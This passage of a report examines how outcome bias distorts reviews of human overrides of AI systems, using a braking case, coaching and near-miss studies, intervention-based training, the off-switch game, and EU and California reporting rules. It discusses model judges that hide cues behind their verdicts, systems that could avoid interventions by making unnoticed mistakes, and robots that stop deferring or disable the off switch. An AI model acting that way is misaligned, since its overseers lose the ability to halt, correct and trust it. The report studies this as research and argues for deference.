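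When a model judges an override, its explanation may not mention that the result influenced its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that model judges often changed their verdicts in response to irrelevant cues, such as the supposed source or date of a text, without acknowledging them. The result of an override could plausibly influence verdicts in the same way.

But companies can test a model reviewer, unlike a person, on both endings of the same case, because a fresh session has no memory of the other ending. A company could give a model the file on the pedestrian case 100 times with the rear-end collision and 100 times with the uneventful stop. If the model called the braking justified in 60 of the first 100 sessions and 90 of the second 100, the ending would have changed its verdict about 30% of the time. That difference would be bias, as long as the file already contained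 everything relevant that the safety driver knew. The company could then remove the ending from the files it uses for real reviews.

### A review of the pedestrian case

Suppose the company reviews the braking described at the start of this report in two stages. Blind reviewers receive the video up to the moment the safety driver pressed the brake, the pedal data and the company's written criteria, but do not learn what the pedestrian or the car behind did next. Their batch of cases also includes uneventful stops and moments when nobody braked.

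Braking was authorised because all three of the company's conditions for it were met. The video shows a pedestrian looking at a phone and walking quickly towards the kerb, close enough to reach the road before the car has passed. The car has kept its speed.

On the company's figures, braking was justified because it prevented an expected harm of 10 and caused an expected harm of 5. The verdict would change if the chance of saving the pedestrian were below 1 in 2,000, or if the chance of a rear-end collision were above about 1 in 220. The reviewers check the rear camera and see that the car behind was at an ordinary distance, so they have no reason to think a collision was that likely.

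They also ask whether gentle braking would have been better. Suppose it would have been half as likely as hard braking to save the pedestrian, with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a rear-end collision and no jolt. Its expected benefit would have been 5 and its expected harm 1, for a net benefit of 4. Hard braking had a net benefit of 5, so it was slightly better.

The blind reviewers seal these two verdicts. Other reviewers then see the whole recording and consider what the braking achieved.

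**The braking was probably not necessary.** The pedestrian stayed on the pavement. However, the recording shows that they looked up only after the car braked, so the noise of the tyres might be why they stayed there. A simulation can show what the software would have done if the pedestrian had stepped out, but not whether the pedestrian would have stepped out. On the company's figures, the chance that the braking prevented a collision with the pedestrian is at most about 1 in 1,000.

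**Beneficial: probably not.** If the braking did save the pedestrian, it was worth even a neck injury. Otherwise, it injured a passenger for nothing.

The same reviewers would reach these verdicts about the uneventful stop:

| Question | Rear-end collision | Uneventful stop |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised? | Yes | Yes |
| Justified? | Yes | Yes |
| Necessary? | Probably not | Probably not |
| Beneficial? | Probably not | Probably not |

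The collision makes the braking far more harmful, but it doesn't change any of the four answers. A manager who still wants to call the braking unjustified has to identify something the collision revealed that the safety driver should have known. The other driver's use of a navigation screen doesn't qualify, because the safety driver had no way to see it.

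## What people, organisations and AI systems learn from reviewed overrides

Suppose the company had skipped the two-stage review. After the rear-end collision, a manager decides the safety driver was wrong to brake and tells all safety drivers to wait until a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb. Suppose also that braking then is too late to help.

On the company's figures, 1,000 situations like this used to lead to an average of two rear-end collisions. Under the new instruction, they lead to an average of one collision with a pedestrian, which does about twice as much harm as the two rear-end collisions combined. But there is a 37% chance that the next 1,000 situations will pass without a car hitting anyone. The manager would then see no collisions of either kind, and the wrong lesson would appear to have worked.

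### Coaches who change the team after a narrow loss

Professional basketball is useful for studying how organisations learn from results because the score shows how close each game was. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow. Teams that lose by one point have usually played about as well as teams that win by one, so a coach has little more reason to change strategy after the loss.

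The researchers used data from more than 20,000 NBA games to examine whether coaches changed their starting line-up for the next game. Coaches were 17% more likely to do so after a loss, according to Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. They did this even when everybody had expected the team to lose, and when the cause was outside the team's control. In a 2011 version of the paper, Lefgren and colleagues found the same pattern among professional football coaches.

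BYU News' *Moral victories might spare you losing again* reports an estimate that coaches' hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season. Every coach in the sample was prone to them. Coaches also changed too little after narrow wins, especially when they should have won easily.

Coaches have strong reasons to learn the right lesson, and they get a new result every few days. A manager reviewing overrides usually gets much less feedback, so there is little reason to expect managers to do better. However, a line-up change is only an indirect sign of how a coach judged the previous game, because some coaches may have changed players to satisfy the team's owners or fans.

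A reviewer of overrides can use the equivalent of the score. In the pedestrian case, the car behind might stop 10 centimetres short of the test car or touch its bumper at walking pace. Both results are almost the same evidence of how risky it is to brake with a car following at that distance. If the company would change its braking rule after the bump, it should also consider changing it after the near miss.

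### Near misses that look like successes

Organisations often don't learn from near misses, though. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert a failure. They argue that managers find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures because they treat near misses as successes.

In one experiment, people including NASA staff judged the manager of an unmanned space mission. Under time pressure, the manager had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version, the mission went smoothly. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because its angle to the sun happened to be favourable. In a third, the angle was unfavourable and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after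 the smooth mission, although the near miss had shown that the flaw was real.

In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to decide whether to drive a Mars rover on through a possible storm or stop. All participants saw the same data on how often the rover failed, but one group also read a paragraph describing earlier near misses. That group was more willing to drive on.

Several uneventful trips are some evidence that the danger is small, so it can be reasonable to feel safer after them. But a near miss often also contains evidence of danger. Suppose an AI agent deletes the wrong folder, which happens to be empty, on a server where nine in ten folders contain files. If the agent makes the same mistake again, there is a 90% chance that it will delete files. A manager who records the task as a success overlooks the agent's mistake, which is the most useful fact in the log.

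### Why a successful override can look like a false alarm

When an override prevents harm, the log shows only the interruption. Suppose a supervisor interrupts AI agents 100 times in a month, and five of those interruptions stop an agent from wrecking a database. Each interruption takes ten minutes, and each repair would have taken 16 hours. The interruptions took 1,000 minutes and saved 4,800 minutes of repairs, but the company's records show only the 1,000 minutes.

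A manager who reads those records might require supervisors to get permission before interrupting the system. The supervisors would then interrupt less often, particularly if they already feared blame for overriding it when it turned out to be right. The better they had been at preventing damage, the less evidence the manager would have that the damage had been likely.

The quiet log doesn't show that the interruptions were unnecessary. The manager can learn more by checking what the agent was doing, or by replaying those actions on a copy of the database.

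Three of the four possible combinations of choice and result can lead people to favour fewer overrides:

| What happened | A lesson people may draw | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Override, no harm | The override was needless | Fewer overrides |
| Override, harm | The override caused the harm | Fewer overrides |
| No override, no harm | The AI can manage alone | Fewer overrides |
| No override, harm | The operator should have stepped in | More overrides |

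People don't always draw these lessons. A team proud of its safety drivers may call every uneventful stop a good catch, even stops for shadows, and so encourage needless braking. A single disaster in the last row can also outweigh hundreds of uneventful days, so an organisation may discourage overrides for years and then suddenly demand far too many.

### Training AI systems on human interventions

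Developers also use overrides to train AI systems. In a common approach, they assume that the system was doing something wrong just before a takeover and that the human did the right thing afterwards. They then train the system to copy the human.

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) assume only that the system was doing something wrong when a person intervened. Their method gives a robot a reward of −1 when someone intervenes and 0 otherwise, and the robot learns by trial and error to act in ways that lead to fewer interventions. It doesn't have to copy the correction, so the person needs to be good at noticing trouble but not necessarily at doing the task. In simulations and on real robot arms, the method did much better than methods that copy the person, especially when the person's corrections were poor.

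The method still treats each intervention as a sign that the robot erred. If a safety driver often brakes for shadows, a car trained this way will learn to avoid shadows. A system could also reduce interventions by making mistakes that its supervisor doesn't notice, which would be a serious problem for an AI agent that takes thousands of steps.

But outcome bias cannot affect these labels unless someone changes them later, because the operator creates each label by intervening, before anybody knows the result.

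Suppose a company does change the labels. Its safety drivers have braked 1,000 times for pedestrians near the kerb, and on average one of those stops prevented a collision. The company could revise the labels in two ways:

- **By what actually happened.** No car hit a pedestrian, so the company relabels all 1,000 takeovers as needless. The one real danger disappears from the training data because the safety driver dealt with it.
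- **By what a simulation shows would have happened.** If the simulation is accurate, the company relabels 999 takeovers as needless and keeps one as necessary.

The simulated labels are much better, but the company can still misuse them. Software trained to predict the most common label will learn to keep its speed every time, and will be right in 99.9% of cases. Software that learns the 1 in 1,000 probability and weighs it against the severity of hitting someone will learn to brake. Software can therefore learn the right lesson from labels based on results if there are enough cases, the missing outcomes are filled in correctly and the training accounts for how serious each outcome is.

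A more recent method combines both kinds of label. In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence described RECAP, which it used to train robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. RECAP uses the results of many attempts to estimate how well a task usually goes from each point, then favours the robot's actions that did better than expected. It labels every human correction as good, whatever happened next. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the robots' output in a given time and roughly halved their failures.

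A robot can learn to fold laundry from results because it can fail hundreds of times with little harm, and anyone can see whether the shirt is folded. Results are much less useful for learning when harm is rare and an override prevents anyone from seeing whether it would have happened.

### The off-switch game

An AI system might also learn from reviews how far to trust the person who can halt it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is a simple mathematical model of this choice. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has three options:

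1. Act immediately, which prevents the human from switching it off.
2. Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. Propose the action and wait, so that the human can allow it or switch the robot off.

The robot's uncertainty is a probability distribution over how much the action is worth to the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models this as a game in which Nature first draws the action's value from that distribution. The human knows more about the value than the robot does, so the robot can use that knowledge by waiting.

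For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −15 with probability 0.3. If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5

A human who never makes mistakes would allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is harmful. Deferring to that human is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot should wait.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice at a rate of *e*, whether the action is good or harmful. The human allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a harmful one with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth:

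0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 15 × *e* = 7 − 11.5*e*

This is more than 2.5 as long as *e* is below 4.5/11.5, or about 0.39. A robot that only maximizes expected value should therefore defer to a human who is wrong a third of the time, but not to one who is wrong half the time.

If the robot were certain that the action was worth +10, acting would be worth 10 and deferring only 10 × (1 − *e*), so even a small error rate would be a reason to disable the off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a more general version of this result. A robot facing a fully rational human never disables its off switch, but a robot facing a human who makes mistakes leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

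#### How biased grading can end deference

Suppose the human's true error rate is 0.2. Deferring is worth 7 − 2.3 = 4.7, much more than acting alone. Out of 100 proposed actions, the human decides as follows:

| | Good actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Human allows | 56 | 6 |
| Human halts | 14 | 24 |

The human has made 20 mistakes, by halting 14 good actions and allowing six harmful ones. But a grader who judges by results sees no harm after any of the 38 halts and marks them all as false alarms. The grader also counts as mistakes the six harmful actions the human allowed and one good action that an unrelated fault spoiled. With 45 recorded mistakes, the human's error rate appears to be 0.45.

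At that rate, deferring seems to be worth 7 − 5.175 = 1.825, less than 2.5, so the robot stops deferring. It loses an average of 2.2 per action as a result, although its arithmetic is correct. Most of the false errors come from the 24 occasions when the human prevented harm.

Even an accurate error rate can be misleading because it combines needless halts with missed dangers. A human who halted 60% of good actions but caught every harmful one would be wrong 42% of the time. Deferring to that human would still be worth 0.7 × 10 × 0.4 = 2.8, more than acting alone. A company that grades operators should therefore report the two kinds of error separately.

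#### Whether the right to halt should depend on a score

One response is that a person's authority to halt an AI system should not depend on the system's estimate of how often that person is wrong. The estimate may be biased, as in this example. It is also least reliable when the system is most mistaken about its own actions, which is when the off switch matters most. A robot that wrongly rated all its actions as good would count the same 38 halts as human errors, even without a biased grader, and would then give less weight to the person trying to stop it.

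The objection is that unconditional deference can make outcomes worse. If the human really is wrong 45% of the time, the robot loses 0.675 per action by deferring. Halting can also cause harm, for example by leaving a car on a railway crossing. And a rule that ignores the operator's record would protect the authority of a careless or malicious operator.

In this example, though, wrongly ending deference is more than three times as bad as wrongly continuing it. If the true error rate is either 0.2 or 0.45, the robot should keep deferring unless it is more than about 77% sure that the rate is 0.45. Deference still depends on the robot's estimate, so this calculation doesn't help if the robot is confidently mistaken.

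A better answer to the objection is to let the organisation decide who may halt the system, and have the system comply with whoever currently holds that authority. The organisation can retrain or replace a poor operator after a review that doesn't judge decisions by their results. This loses some value when the operator is bad and the organisation is slow to notice, but it prevents a biased error rate, or the system's own mistake about its actions, from disabling the off switch.

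### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act similarly requires that operators be able to override or stop a high-risk system, regardless of how often they have been right. This requirement is not yet in force because the EU delayed its high-risk rules through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text sets fixed start dates instead of waiting for supporting measures to be ready. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives these dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

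The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it does not require anyone to report how often people override them. The reporting duty in Article 73 instead covers serious incidents. These are incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
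- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider generally has up to 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, so it may have little effect until the delayed rules start.

The Commission published draft guidance on serious-incident reports in September 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that, under the omnibus, the office will supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and will receive serious-incident reports.

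An override that prevents a death is not a serious incident, so regulators will not learn about it this way. An override that causes a death is harder to classify. If a doctor rejects a correct diagnosis from an AI system and the patient dies, the provider could argue that the doctor, not the system, caused the death. Under the rule, providers have a reason to blame harm on the override. Regulators could reduce this problem by asking for the log of what the system recommended and when the operator rejected it.

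### What California counted, and what it counts now

A former rule in the California Code of Regulations counted overrides directly. It also required companies to report their test mileage, the cause of each disengagement and who or what initiated it.

Journalists and investors compared companies by miles driven per disengagement. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* described 124 disengagements by Waymo cars in 635,868 miles as 124 failures of the technology. That is one every 5,128 miles, but readers can't tell from that figure how many of the takeovers were precautions. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) pointed out that companies also reported different things, which made the comparison unreliable.

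The number also gave companies a reason to discourage takeovers. The self-driving truck company Starsky Robotics describes its own experience of this in HackerNoon's *Why Miles Per Disengagement Misses the Point*. Managers displayed miles per disengagement on a large status board and made clear that investors cared about it. The number improved for several weeks. Then the chief technology officer rode in the truck and found that it still had problems. The safety driver had been leaving the system on unless the truck endangered other traffic, believing that this helped the company.

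This is one company's story, but it shows how a count can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019) made a similar criticism and argued that the state should measure how safely companies test their cars instead of how good the prototypes are.

California adopted its replacement on 28 April 2026. Companies must now file monthly reports of takeovers made in response to system failures, but not of precautionary takeovers. The January 2026 draft, California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026), limits these failures to ones that stop the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis".

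California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires this reporting to start 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on the day they were adopted. It also requires companies to report these failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company must report a failure even if its simulator showed that the car would not have crashed.

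California DMV's new form, the *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, has fields for the time, the place and one or more of nine causes, such as software, weather or other road users. It has no field for injuries, although a collision can be listed as a cause. It also doesn't cover what the safety driver saw or feared, so the state would have to request more information before judging whether a takeover was justified.

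The company still has to decide what counts as a failure. In the pedestrian case, it could call the braking a precaution and not report it, or decide that the software should have slowed down and report it. If the company decides after the rear-end collision, the collision could influence its decision. It also has a reason to report few failures. According to California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies applying to deploy cars that still need a human ready to take over must submit the previous year's failures.

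California's new hard-braking reports don't fill this gap because, according to the California DMV, they cover only braking in autonomous mode. They would probably leave out a safety driver's stop, because pressing the brake gives the driver control. The DMV also limited the reports to roads with higher speed limits, partly because counting harmless safety manoeuvres could mislead the public.

| Rule | What it counts | Would it count the uneventful stop? | Incentive it may create |
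|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incidents | Serious harm that an AI system leads to | No | Blame harm on the operator |
| California's former rule | Technical failures and takeovers needed for safety | Yes, if safety required the takeover | Take over less often, or call takeovers routine |
| California's system failures | Takeovers in response to a malfunction or degraded performance | Only if the company decides that the software failed | Call failures precautions |
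| California's hard braking | Hard braking in autonomous mode on faster roads | Probably not | Make the software brake more gently, even when hard braking is safer |

The new California rules may not last in their current form. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) reports that the state's Teamsters union has promised legal action and that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

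The change is probably an improvement for safety drivers, who have less reason to hesitate now that a precautionary takeover no longer worsens a number the public uses to rank their employer. But the state has stopped collecting the cases that could show whether those precautions were sensible. Unless companies review these cases voluntarily, people will probably not learn more about braking for pedestrians until there is a crash.
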